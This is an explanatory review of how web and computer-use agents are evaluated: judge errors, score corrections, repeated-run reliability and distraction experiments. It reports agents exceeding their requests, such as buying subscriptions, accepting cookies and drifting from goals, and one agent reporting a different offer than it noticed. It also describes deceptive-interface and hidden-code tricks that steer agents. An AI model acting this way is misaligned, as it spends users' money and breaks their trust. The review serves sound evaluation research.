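When the team rescored published benchmarks with the verifier, GPT-5's success rate fell from 90.6% to 71.0% on WebVoyager and from 62.0% to 48.6% on Online-Mind2Web. Because the verifier marks many successful runs as failures, the true rates may well lie between the original and rescored figures.

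### Wrong verdicts among the failures

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 150 runs that benchmark scripts had marked as failures. GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model read every run. Two groups of people then independently reviewed 104 of them, including every run on which the models disagreed.

Of the 150 verdicts checked, 23 (15.3%) were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.4% to 22.0%. In 16 cases (10.7%), the agent had completed the task but the script marked it as a failure. In the other 7 (4.7%), the task was impossible. One required the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data, and several on live sites failed because of search engines that no longer worked or tests meant to block bots.

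The type of script made a large difference. Script errors accounted for 5 of the 23 failure verdicts on WebArena, where many scripts compare text, but none of the 24 on WorkArena, where scripts check the records and fields that the agent changed. These samples are small, and the reviewers' estimates of the share of wrong verdicts ranged from 7.7% to 20.2% on the 104 runs that all of them labelled.

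The 10.7% error rate is a share of failure verdicts, so it can't be compared directly with the 44% of real successes that scripts missed in 2025. People counted 356 of the earlier 1,302 runs as successes, or 27%. At that rate, scripts that miss 44% of successes would be wrong in about 15% of their failure verdicts. This is roughly consistent with the 10.7% figure, as one might expect, since 93 of the 150 audited runs came from the earlier collection.

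The problem persists with newer agents. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, October 2026) reported on GPT-5.5's runs of 165 WebArena tasks in four settings. Human review raised the success rate by 5.5 to 8.5 percentage points, including from 30.9% to 38.2% in the best setting.

Their reviewers always relied first on the state of the website, then on screenshots from before and after each action, the results of the actions, and the final answer. The agent's own notes came last and could never override what the website showed. But like Dong and colleagues, they reviewed only failures, so their corrections could only raise the score.

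Scripts also pass runs they should fail. *trajectory-judge* (2026) cites studies in which checks of the final state passed runs that broke the required procedure or returned nothing. These runs came from τ-bench, a test of agents that use software tools.

Several groups have tried to fix WebArena. *Surfer 2* (2025) corrected wrong prices, names and dates in WebArena's tasks and answers, and some of the changes affected which runs passed. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) uses WebArena-Verified, a public release with audited answers and stricter scripts. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) reports that even this version can reject valid work, because some of its scripts look for a particular request from the browser and don't recognise a forum post that an agent created by another route. Two scores on "WebArena" may therefore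 be based on different answers and checks.

### Judges that inspect the website themselves

A judge that only reads the recorded run can't see what the recording left out. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a judge is most useful when it reads evidence that the agent did not use. One way to get such evidence is to let the judge operate the computer after the agent finishes.

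Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, built a judge that checks the result by acting on the site, but only when necessary. It first looks at the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions, from which another model has removed the agent's plans. If these aren't enough to decide, it looks at earlier screenshots, and it acts only if those aren't enough either. Checking a task is often easier than doing it. To buy a book, an agent must search, order and pay, while the judge can open the order page. In the restaurant example, it could open the user's reservations and look for a booking for two.

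*VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) splits the judging of a run between two models. The Judge turns the task into a list of checks and marks each one satisfied, violated or unresolved. If the existing evidence doesn't settle the outcome, a second model, the Probe, inspects the unresolved items and reports back, at most twice. One violated check fails the run, so if the user wanted notes on every slide of a presentation, the Judge can stop at the first slide without any.

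The researchers trained the Judge to decide what to check and when to stop. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, the Judge agreed with the benchmark's scripts 82.0% of the time with probing and 74.1% without it. Its average agreement across desktop, mobile and web tasks was 74.1%, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.4 when given worked examples and used in the same role.

On web tasks alone, the Judge agreed with a set of scripts only 62.75% of the time. The test used 100 runs on the harder part of WebArena-Verified, and the Judge had not been trained on websites. Some of the disagreements may have been the scripts' mistakes.

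Wang and colleagues instruct the Probe only to inspect, but its clicks still change the state of the computer, so each run can be checked cleanly only once. On a live website, a wrong click by the judge could cancel the reservation it was meant to confirm.

### Correcting a score for the judge's errors

If a judge's error rates are known, simple arithmetic shows how they distort a score. Let *s* be the true success rate. The judge passes some of the real successes and some of the failures:

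observed rate = *s* × sensitivity + (1 − *s*) × false-positive rate

Suppose an agent actually succeeds in 40% of runs and the judge has a sensitivity of 90%. If the judge's false-positive rate is 22%, the observed success rate is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.22 = 0.49, or 49%. If the false-positive rate is 45%, the observed success rate is 63%. A strict judge makes the observed rate too low. On the 140 runs, the Universal Verifier had a sensitivity of 68% and a false-positive rate of 1%. With those rates, the same agent would appear to succeed in only 28% of runs.

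Lenient judges also make the differences between agents look smaller. If a judge passes 90% of successful runs and 45% of failed ones, an agent that succeeds in 40% of runs would score 63%, and one that succeeds in 10% would score 49.5%. The true gap of 30 points would shrink to 13.5.

Solving the equation for *s* gives a correction known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out:

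*s* = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

For the observed 63%, this gives (0.63 − 0.45) / (0.90 − 0.45) = 0.40, which is the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes using this correction whenever a model judges the results, and estimating the two error rates from runs that people have labelled. *Catching One in Five* (2026) likewise argues that a judge's measured error rate should be used to correct the reported score, not just be listed beside it.

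*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator is small, as it is with a weak judge. In the example, dividing by 0.45 turns an error of 3 points in the observed rate into an error of almost 7 points in the corrected rate. Using the same error rates for several agents also assumes that the judge is equally accurate on all of them.

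A judge's error rates may not carry over from one set of runs to another, even for the same agent. Online-Mind2Web's judge, WebJudge, passed 32.2% of 298 Fara-7B runs. On 106 labelled runs by the same agent on the same benchmark, WebJudge with o4-mini had a sensitivity of 88% and a false-positive rate of 40%. Correcting the 32.2% pass rate for these errors gives a true success rate of −16%, which is impossible. The labelled runs may have been too few or unlike the rest, or the judge may have run with different settings. It is safer to have people label a random sample of the same runs that the judge scores.

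## Repeated runs of the same task

Most of the scores so far come from a single run of each task. An agent that books a table correctly today may get it wrong tomorrow on the same page with the same instruction. Researchers run each task several times to find out how often this happens.

### Why long tasks fail more often

In the simplest model, every step has the same chance of success, *p*, and the steps are independent. An agent then completes a task of *n* steps with probability *p<sup>n</sup>*. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right would complete a 50-step task 61% of the time, since 0.99<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.61. At 95% per step, it would complete a 20-step task 36% of the time. To complete nine out of ten 50-step tasks, it would have to get about 99.8% of its steps right.

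Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), found that a constant rate of failure fitted agents' results well on a set of mostly software tasks, with task length measured by the time a person would need. If the rate of failure is constant, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so 80% becomes 64%.

Real runs differ from the model because agents can recover from errors. If an agent makes a mistake on 5% of its steps but notices and corrects half of those mistakes, its chance of completing 20 steps rises from 36% to 60%.

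One error can also cause others. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) tests agents on self-hosted business software. In one task, Claude Opus 4.6 had to enter a company, Arcturus Digital, as a customer in an accounting program. It also filled in the name of the company's contact person, and the program saved an individual customer instead of a company. The agent then attached two invoices, a payment and a journal entry to the wrong record. It lost only 1 of the task's 33 points for the missing company, but it lost another 9 because four later checks failed for the same reason.

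Earlier mistakes also stay in the model's input and may make new ones more likely, an effect that *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls self-conditioning. Based on a manual reading of failed runs, the paper estimates that about 33% of failures on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, seemed to fit this pattern. It cautions that whether a step was correct is often a matter of opinion.

Difficulty may also be concentrated in a few steps. In the puzzles in *LEAD* (2026), a model that was consistently wrong on one step almost never finished, even though it handled the rest well. A majority vote over several attempts didn't help. On a website, a calendar that the agent can't operate could have the same effect.

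The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) concludes that assuming each step succeeds or fails independently is a useful baseline but not an established law. Its evidence suggests that runs tend either to go well or to go badly wrong, and researchers can't yet reliably predict which will happen.

Results from tasks of different lengths can't establish how the risk of failure changes during a run. Ord later concluded that agents' failure rate falls as a task goes on, but *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that differences between tasks would produce the same pattern. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure at every step and the other half carry 10%. The average risk at the first step is 5.5%. After 20 steps, 82% of the runs on easy tasks are still going, but only 12% of those on hard tasks, so the average risk among the surviving runs falls to 2.2% even though the risk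 on each task hasn't changed. Repeated runs of the same task avoid this problem.

### Two agents with the same average

Researchers summarise repeated runs with two measures. pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* runs of a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. To estimate them, a tester runs each task *n* times, counts the successes, *c*, and averages these expressions over all tasks:

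pass@k: 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k: C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*, and it is zero if there are fewer than *k* runs to choose from. Suppose an agent succeeds in four of five runs and *k* is 3. There are ten ways to choose three of the five runs, and four of those groups contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 0.4. Every group contains at least one success, so the estimate of pass@3 is 1. Cubing the success rate of 4/5 would give 0.51 for pass^3, but this method overestimates pass^3 on average because chance variation in *c* raises the cube more than it lowers it.

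Two agents with the same average can differ greatly on these measures. For example, one might solve the same seven out of ten tasks on every run and fail the other three, while another has a 70% chance of solving each task.

| | Always solves the same seven in ten | Solves every task 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| pass@3 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| pass^3 | 0.70 | 0.34 |
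| pass^10 | 0.70 | 0.03 |

A user can learn which tasks to give the agent with fixed abilities and then let it work unsupervised, but has to check the other agent's work every time. The other agent may still be more useful for work that is easy to check and harmless to repeat, such as looking up a price, since three attempts will almost always include a correct one. Repeating a restaurant booking is riskier because three attempts could leave the user with three reservations.

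Real agents fall between these two. For example, in *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026) ran 187 shopping tasks from WebArena three times with each of three models. The last column shows how often an agent would solve a task in all three runs if every task were equally hard for it.

| Model | Average | Solved at least once | Solved every time | Every time, if all tasks were equally hard |
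|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.8% | 54.0% | 42.3% | 10.9% |
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 46.0% | 54.0% | 38.5% | 9.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 38.5% | 46.5% | 27.8% | 5.7% |

All three agents are much closer to the one with fixed abilities, but between 12% and 19% of the tasks succeeded in some runs and failed in others. This variation also affects comparisons between agents. When Hajimiri and colleagues compared a plain agent with one that had an added memory or skill module, at the same number of steps, the plain agent could win in one run and lose in another.

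An average pass rate can be stable while individual results change. *ComponentBench* (2026) reports two runs each of 278 browser tasks. When the models used a browser-automation tool, the average pass rate changed by at most 1.4 points between runs, but between 2.5% and 9% of individual tasks changed from pass to fail or the reverse. The average is stable enough to rank models whose scores are far apart, but a user can't rely on it to predict whether a particular task will succeed.

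On long tasks, the differences can be much larger. In three attempts at the same personnel task in *SaaS-Bench*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned 0%, 21% and 68% of the points. *SaaS-Bench* attributes this to early choices, such as which program to open first or whether to retry a failed operation, that use up steps the agent needs later. It rules out the environment as a cause because the testers reset the software before each run. But page loading times can still vary after a reset, and Hajimiri and colleagues list slow loading among the reasons that runs differ.

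### Ten runs of 361 desktop tasks

In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of such differences by repeating the same tasks while changing one condition at a time. They used 361 desktop tasks from OSWorld, only a few of which open real web pages. Agent S3, a harness they ran with GPT-5, solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs and about 36% in all ten, so it solved about 42% in some runs but not others.

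The experiments usually ran each task three times under each condition. Tasks differ so much in difficulty that comparing averages can miss a real effect, so the experiments compared each task with itself across conditions, using two paired tests.

McNemar's test compares the number of tasks that the agent solves every time under the new condition but not under the old one (gains, *b*) with the number that it solves every time under the old condition but not under the new one (losses, *c*). Tasks whose status didn't change are left out. If the condition made no difference, gains and losses should be about equal. The test statistic is (*b* − *c*)<sup>2</sup> / (*b* + *c*), and a value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. With 30 gains and 10 losses, for instance, it is 10.

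The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also detects partial progress, such as a task going from one success in three runs to two. It ranks tasks by how much their number of successes changed, then compares the ranks of the gains with those of the losses.

A language model normally picks each word partly at random. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues turned this off for three small open models and kept other work on the server from affecting the calculations. pass^3 rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen3-VL. All three changes were statistically significant. Even then, Qwen3-VL's average success rate was 29.3%, well above its pass^3, so it still completed some tasks in one run and failed them in another, presumably because of small differences in timing or on the screen.

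Each model then wrote a plan before the first run and followed it in every run, again with the randomness off. pass^3 was 21.9% for Qwen3-VL, 18.8% for OpenCUA and 16.9% for UI-TARS-1.5. Only OpenCUA did clearly better than under ordinary conditions. The plans may have been poor because the models wrote them before trying the task.

**Cosmetic changes to the screen.** In another experiment, two of the three runs took place on desktops with a different wallpaper, cursor size, dock position, icon style or time zone. Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass^3 fell from 61.2% to 55.7%, a significant drop. GPT-5's fell from 45.4% to 41.6%, which could be chance, and Kimi K2.5's hardly changed. Moving the dock doesn't change the order in which agents should work through a task, so some of Claude's successes evidently depended on details that shouldn't matter.

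**Clearer instructions and feedback** had larger effects. The table shows pass^3 for the original instructions, for rewritten ones, and for two kinds of retry with the original instructions. Both kinds of retry gave the agent up to five further attempts.

| Model | Original | Clearer instructions | Retries, told only that it failed | Retries with specific feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.4% | 57.6% | 55.7% | 63.2% |
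| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 67.3% | 66.8% | 70.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 35.7% | 38.2% | 49.6% | 63.4% |

GPT-5 and Claude did about as well with one attempt at a clear instruction as with up to six attempts at a vague one. Some of the original instructions were ambiguous. For example, when a task asked for a "note" on a slide, Kimi added a comment, but the scoring script checked for speaker notes. Kimi succeeded on the next attempt, after the simulated user's feedback explained the difference.

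However, GPT-5 wrote the clearer instructions after reading the scoring script. In one task, a user wanted the addresses of five self-service machines in Shenzhen, but the faulty script accepted exactly three. The rewritten instruction asked for three, and the agent went from failing all three runs to succeeding in all three. Gains like this come from matching the instruction to the script's mistakes, which no real user could do. People also had to correct 25 of the 361 rewrites, because 20 made the task impossible and 5 made it too easy.

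The simulated user, a language model, also had access to the script's requirements and gave feedback only after a failed attempt. On a real website, the user may not know that the run failed. The experiment supports asking the user about unclear points before acting, but such questions probably couldn't achieve much better results than it reports.

**Plans from earlier runs.** Starting from the clearer instructions, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had a model compare successful and failed runs of each task, then write advice and a plan for the next runs. After two rounds, pass^3 had risen from 57.6% to 65.1% for GPT-5 and from 38.2% to 42.4% for Kimi. Claude's fell from 67.3% to 63.2% after the first round, then rose to 66.2% after the second. The researchers suspect that Claude often solved tasks by writing code whose effects didn't show on the screen, so the reviewing model's advice was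 incomplete. Each plan was based on earlier runs of the same task, and the reviewing model was given the correct verdicts on those runs, so the method would suit an errand that a user repeats every week better than a new one.

### Faults on the way to the website

Tests that repeat tasks on a stable copy of a website leave out dropped connections and server failures. *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) adds these faults to existing tests without changing the agent or the website. Its software is a proxy between the two that passes on every request and can delay or replace the page that comes back. The tester chooses the type of fault and when it occurs, such as on the first visit to a certain page.

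GPT-4o attempted 660 WebArena tasks, 112 REAL tasks and 643 WebVoyager tasks. For a network error, the software waited ten seconds and showed an error page. For a server error, it returned the general error code 500. The last two columns show the results when the agent was instructed to reload the page, as a person probably would.

| Test | No fault | Network error | Server error | Network error, told to reload | Server error, told to reload |
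|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 12.4% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 7.1% | 9.0% |
| REAL | 17.0% | 4.5% | 7.1% | 3.6% | 8.9% |
| WebVoyager | 42.0% | 2% | 30% | 41% | 41% |

On WebArena, the agents gave up early when they met a fault. They averaged 12.6 steps without one and about 3 with either a server error or a broken connection. Server errors did less harm on WebVoyager, probably because its harness sends the agent to Google when it meets an error. When the connection was broken, the agent couldn't reach Google either.

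The effect of slow scripts also depended on the harness. Kara and colleagues delayed the scripts that make a page's buttons and images work. Agents that used the Playwright library did notably worse once the delay passed five seconds, while WebVoyager's agent, which uses a different library, got worse only after 30 seconds.

WAREX can also change a site's layout or add new features, but the paper reports no success rates for such changes. Its one experiment with altered content used malicious pop-ups. GPT-4o was already an old model in 2025, and today's agents would very likely cope better with an error page. In the journal version of *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2026), training a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on runs that had recovered from faults raised its recovery rate by 88.9% in relative terms.

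### Whether reliability rises with capability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, first released in February 2026 and later revised, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues argue that reliability needs its own measurements because more capable models don't necessarily become more reliable. They take four dimensions of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous, and measure them in twelve ways.

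| Dimension | What it covers | How they measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, similar actions and similar costs | Five runs of each task |
| Robustness | Whether success survives faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Success rate under the change, divided by the normal rate |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its results | The agent's own rating after each task, compared with the outcome |
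| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how much harm this does | A language model's review, weighted by severity |

For a task that an agent solves with probability *p*, outcome consistency is (2*p* − 1)<sup>2</sup>. It is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that always solves the same 70% of tasks and always fails the rest would score 1, while one with a 70% chance on every task would score 0.16. The overall reliability score averages the first three dimensions. Safety is left out because averaging would hide the catastrophic damage done by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes such damage the other 1%.

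Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 research tasks that involve browsing and files, and τ-bench simulates customer service. The researchers used only 26 of τ-bench's tasks because earlier work had found errors in many of the others. Across models released over 24 months, overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy improved much more.

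Newer models broke fewer rules, and on average their confidence was closer to their actual success rate. But on GAIA, their confidence scores were no better at distinguishing successes from failures, and some recent models' scores were worse. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning still lowered many models' performance. Outcome consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways, so their runs vary more.

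The formula may explain part of this. A weak model that fails a task every time gets the highest possible consistency score, while a better model that solves it half the time scores zero. The better model is less predictable, but few users would prefer the weaker one.

pass^k gives a more favourable picture, because an agent gets no credit for failing every time. Dividing pass^3 by the average success rate shows how much of an agent's success survives the demand for three successes in a row. In the OSWorld study, under the original conditions, the share was 87% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 79% for GPT-5 and 70% for Kimi K2.5, and between 55% and 67% for the three small models. The order matches that of their average success rates exactly. On this evidence, more capable agents do repeat their successes more often. These are only six models in several harnesses, though, and even the best of them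 lost an eighth of its successes.

Fault robustness was near its maximum for most models in the study by Rabanser and colleagues, in contrast to the large drops in WAREX. Many of their models are much newer than GPT-4o, and the faults in their tests were failed calls to software tools, which may be easier for a model to recognise than a half-loaded web page. Neither of their benchmarks has agents click through live websites, and they used a single harness for each, so the results may not carry over to computer-use agents.

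An agent needs to be more reliable when no one checks its work. One that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may work well for someone who reviews every result, but it would be a poor choice for placing orders overnight.

### When the page changes between runs

On a live website, conditions may differ between two runs of the same task. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) lists location, time of day and temporary changes on the server as factors that affect an agent's behaviour. If an agent books a table on Monday and fails on Tuesday, it may have made a mistake, or the restaurant may have filled up or changed its booking form. More runs would give a more precise success rate for that week, but they wouldn't distinguish the agent's mistakes from changes on the site.

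*PersonaTrail* (2026) repeated its tests on live websites three times, with the models' random word choice turned off, and the average success rates had a standard deviation of at most 1.4 points. The paper attributes this variation mainly to changes on the websites. However, Hajimiri and colleagues note that a model's output can still vary at a fixed setting because of the hardware it runs on, so some of the variation may come from the model. ComponentBench's results also show that a stable average doesn't mean the same tasks succeeded each time.

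Three runs in one week also can't show whether an agent will still work if a site is redesigned next year. *TimeWarp* (2026) points out that websites usually change over long periods, so a live test would have to run just as long. By then, the correct answer to a task may have changed.

The judge's errors can also make an agent look less reliable than it is. If an agent completes a task every time and the judge recognises 90% of real successes, with independent errors from run to run, the judge would pass all ten runs only 35% of the time (0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.35). The agent would then look about as unreliable as GPT-5 did on OSWorld.

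Some tasks change the website. After a successful restaurant booking, for example, the next run starts with one fewer table available and perhaps a warning about a duplicate reservation. ClawBench avoids this by blocking the final request, but the site can still change for other reasons.

To measure the effect of one change, a tester needs a copy of the site that they can edit. *WebPageBench* (2026) provides pages on which a single switch replaces one control and leaves everything else, including the instruction, unchanged. A tester could do the same with the restaurant's form by replacing the party-size menu with a plain number field and running the booking many times with each. If the number field raised the success rate by more than chance would explain, the menu contributed to the failures.

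## Experiments on getting sidetracked

In October 2024, while Anthropic was recording demonstrations of its first computer-use model, the model left a coding task and began looking through photographs of Yellowstone National Park. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* describes this as an amusing error but doesn't explain how the model reached the photographs or how often it got sidetracked. To measure such behaviour, researchers plant a distraction and count how often agents follow it.

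An agent gets sidetracked when it spends steps on, or finishes, something other than what the user asked for, and nobody told it to. If the task is to book a restaurant table, this could happen in several ways:

- The agent follows something on the page that the task doesn't need, such as a banner for gift vouchers.
- It puts a subtask in place of the goal. The site asks for an account, and the agent creates one and stops without booking a table.
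- It drops a constraint. The user asked to sit outdoors, and the agent books a table indoors.
- It does something extra, such as signing the user up for a newsletter.

Attackers can also hijack an agent by hiding instructions in a page, but most of the distractions in these experiments might appear on an ordinary shop or news site.

### Pop-ups and wrong prices in an online shop

In *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, Shi, Fang and Chen (2026) tested seven deceptive tricks in a self-hosted online shop. Each run started on unaltered pages, and software added the trick when the agent reached a certain point. Five agents attempted the same 45 purchases with each trick, using both a screenshot and the accessibility tree.

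Some tricks were meant to attract a click. A pop-up offered 90% off, and a banner built into the page displayed a similar message. In personalised versions, a language model wrote the message to suit the user's goal. Other tricks redirected a link the agent needed, added an unrequested item such as a donation to the cart, or raised the total to 120% of the correct sum.

Every agent worked under two sets of instructions. One only warned that websites may not be trustworthy. The other told the agent to distrust pop-ups and banners, avoid links that leave the site, and check before paying that the cart held only what the user requested and that the total added up. If the total looked wrong, the agent had to stop.

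The table shows how often each agent fell for a trick, as a share of the runs that reached it. The first figure is for the short warning and the second is for the detailed rules.

| Model | Pop-up | Personalised pop-up | Item added to cart | Total raised by 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0% → 0% | 2% → 0% | 100% → 11% | 100% → 100% |
| GPT-4o | 53% → 6% | 83% → 6% | 100% → 14% | 100% → 88% |
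| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62% → 41% | 100% → 89% | 100% → 27% | 100% → 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58% → 21% | 84% → 26% | 100% → 19% | 100% → 75% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 100% → 34% | 100% → 49% | 100% → 26% | 100% → 83% |

No agent clicked an ordinary banner, but nearly all of them followed the redirected link every time, including under the detailed rules. Some checkout figures come from few runs because the weaker agents often failed before checkout. Qwen, for example, completed only 17% of the price tasks under the short warning, or about eight purchases.

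A pop-up appears in front of the page and shows a button just when the agent is choosing what to click next. It also advertises a discount, which seems relevant to someone making a purchase, and the personalised version seems even more relevant. A banner is easier to ignore because it doesn't interrupt the task.

When the total at checkout is wrong, no prompt appears for the agent to click, and the checkout button works as usual. The only warning is that the figures don't add up. To catch the error, the agent has to check a figure that the task never mentioned. A person might miss it too, since tax and shipping often raise a total.

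Two further tests with GPT-5.1 under the detailed rules support this explanation. The agent's completion rate ranged from 23% to 63% depending on how it was shown the page, but it missed the 20% increase every time, so trouble reading the page was probably not the main problem. It caught more of the errors when the total was 1.5 times or twice the correct price, so it may have been judging whether the total looked plausible without adding up the items. The rules helped much more with spotting an extra item, which is easier because the agent only has to compare the cart with the request.

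Completion scores can hide this kind of failure. Under the short warning, GPT-5.1 completed 59% of the tasks with a wrong total, more than any other agent. The benchmark's script counted these purchases as successes, even though the agent accepted the inflated total every time it reached the checkout.

### One decision at a time

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MIRAGE-Bench*, found that agents engaged with pop-ups much less often. They stopped recorded runs just before a risky decision, gave the stored instruction, history and page to a range of models, and asked each model for its next action. The pop-ups were advertisements, surveys and notifications, inserted as text in the accessibility tree. A model judge then decided whether the action was faithful to the information the model had been given.

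Claude 3.7 Sonnet responded wrongly to 15% of the pop-ups, Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 8%, and every other model to about 2% or fewer. GPT-4o's rate was zero, although a slightly older version clicked 53% of the ordinary pop-ups in the shop. Zhang, Sun and colleagues note that earlier experiments with images had also found agents easy to distract, and suggest that the form in which an agent receives the page makes a difference.

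Test length probably matters too. A frozen step gives the agent one chance to make a mistake, while a pop-up in a live run may stay open for several steps. If an agent had a 10% chance of clicking it at each of five steps, it would click at least once in 41% of runs (1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.41). The two studies also used different messages, so comparing them can't show how much of the gap comes from the images alone.

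### Advertisements and an unwanted subscription

An agent may ignore an advertisement because it recognises the ad as irrelevant, or because the harness never presents the ad as something to click. Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl (2025), in *Machine-Readable Ads*, built a copy of the Austrian news site tt.com to find out what agents notice. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash each attempted ten tasks ten times, for a total of 300 runs, using Browser Use, a harness that relies mainly on the page's code. The researchers also varied the advertisements in further experiments.

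When asked to take out a subscription, Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini never clicked a picture banner that led to the subscription page. Drawing a button on the picture made no difference. When the researchers placed a real HTML button over the picture, Claude and GPT-4o clicked a banner in seven of ten runs and Gemini in five. Adding descriptive text outside the visible page raised this to nine or ten runs out of ten for all three. OpenAI's Operator, which works from screenshots, never clicked the banners with either kind of button.

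These banners would have helped with the task, so ignoring them didn't show that the agent was focused. A change in the page's code that a person might never see could make the agent click nearly every time on an advertisement it would otherwise overlook.

The most expensive mistake came from a task that asked the agent to find and enter a sweepstake. The site offered a chance to win a trip, but only to people who bought a digital subscription. GPT-4o and Claude each bought one in all ten runs, and Gemini did so in seven. In its other three runs, Gemini didn't recognise the offer as a sweepstake. None of the agents bought a subscription to read a paywalled sports article, even when the article suited the task. They apparently treated payment as part of the task when the requested entry depended on it.

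Nitu and colleagues describe this as a failure to weigh costs against benefits. However, their instruction included invented card details to use if needed, which an agent could reasonably read as permission to pay. Operator refused to enter any sweepstakes, and it normally asks the user to confirm purchases.

Agents also did smaller things that nobody had asked for. When asked only to summarise a headline, Claude and Gemini accepted all cookies in every run, although the cookie notice was at the bottom of the page and they could have ignored it. GPT-4o ignored the notice. None of the three agents was persuaded by a much pushier notice saying that 97.3% of users chose full activation.

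The agents sometimes pursued an easier goal than the one they were given. When the researchers placed an offer for a combined print and digital subscription one screen further down, every agent settled for the first partly relevant offer it found. After the researchers asked explicitly for discount codes, Claude found the combined offer in eight of ten runs, Gemini in one and GPT-4o in none. In one run, GPT-4o mentioned the right banner in its reasoning but then reported a different offer.

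### When the user changes the request

A user may remember a requirement or correct a mistake while the agent is already working. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents handle such changes on 165 WebArena tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote each task as an opening request and a later message that added a detail, corrected an error or withdrew a condition, and the researchers reviewed the rewritten tasks by hand. Together, the two parts meant the same as the original task, so the benchmark's existing scripts could still check the outcome.

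The experiment first recorded how the agent handled the opening request alone. It then replayed the first 60% of that run, inserted the message, and let the agent continue. It didn't reset the website, so anything the agent had already entered was still there.

After a message that added a detail, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 55% of the tasks, Sonnet 4.5 completed 44% and Haiku 4.5 completed 38%. Three models with freely available weights completed between 23% and 30%. Most successes came within ten actions of the message. Without the message, Opus met the full request in 13% of tasks, so it used the new information in many cases. For each model, at most five of the 165 tasks succeeded without the message but failed with it, so the message rarely did harm.

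One failure shows that an agent can acknowledge a change to its task without making the change on the website. The user wanted to compare walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University, then added that the trip should start at Randyland, a place in Pittsburgh. The agent could acknowledge the message but leave the old starting point in the "From" field, so its answer compared times for the wrong trip. In the successful run, the agent edited the field and recalculated both routes before answering.

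The overall success rates don't show how many failures the interruption caused, because the comparison run received only the opening request and some tasks would have failed without the interruption. Gan and colleagues found that even GPT-5.5 failed most tasks in the same set when given the whole request at the start.

In runs with up to three messages, Opus's success rate rose from 21% after one message to 36% after two and 42% after three. The rise is partly due to the test's design, since every message contained something the agent needed. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate fell from 21.2% after two messages to 20.6% after three. Zou and colleagues take this as a sign that later updates can interfere with earlier ones, but the difference is a single task.

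OpenAI acknowledges that its earlier models sometimes treated a message sent during a task as a new goal and lost track of the original request or its constraints. The company says GPT-6 Astra can answer a side question or take on a new requirement without dropping the original task, but its announcement doesn't include a success rate.

### Goal drift in long runs

An agent can also lose its goal gradually, without a pop-up or a new message. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured this in simulated stock trading. They gave each agent a goal in its system instructions and either exposed it to competing objectives or had it work for a long time on an intermediate aim. In the second case, the agent may start to treat the intermediate aim as its goal. For example, an agent asked to book a table might come to treat creating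 an account as the whole task.

All the agents drifted from their goals to some extent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could keep to its goal over 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), while GPT-4o mini drifted at every length tested. Agents drifted more when they spent longer on the intermediate goal, but careful system instructions reduced the drift considerably.

The agents drifted more through inaction, by keeping stocks that didn't fit the goal, than by making bad trades. This kind of drift is hard to find in an action log, because failing to sell a stock leaves no entry.

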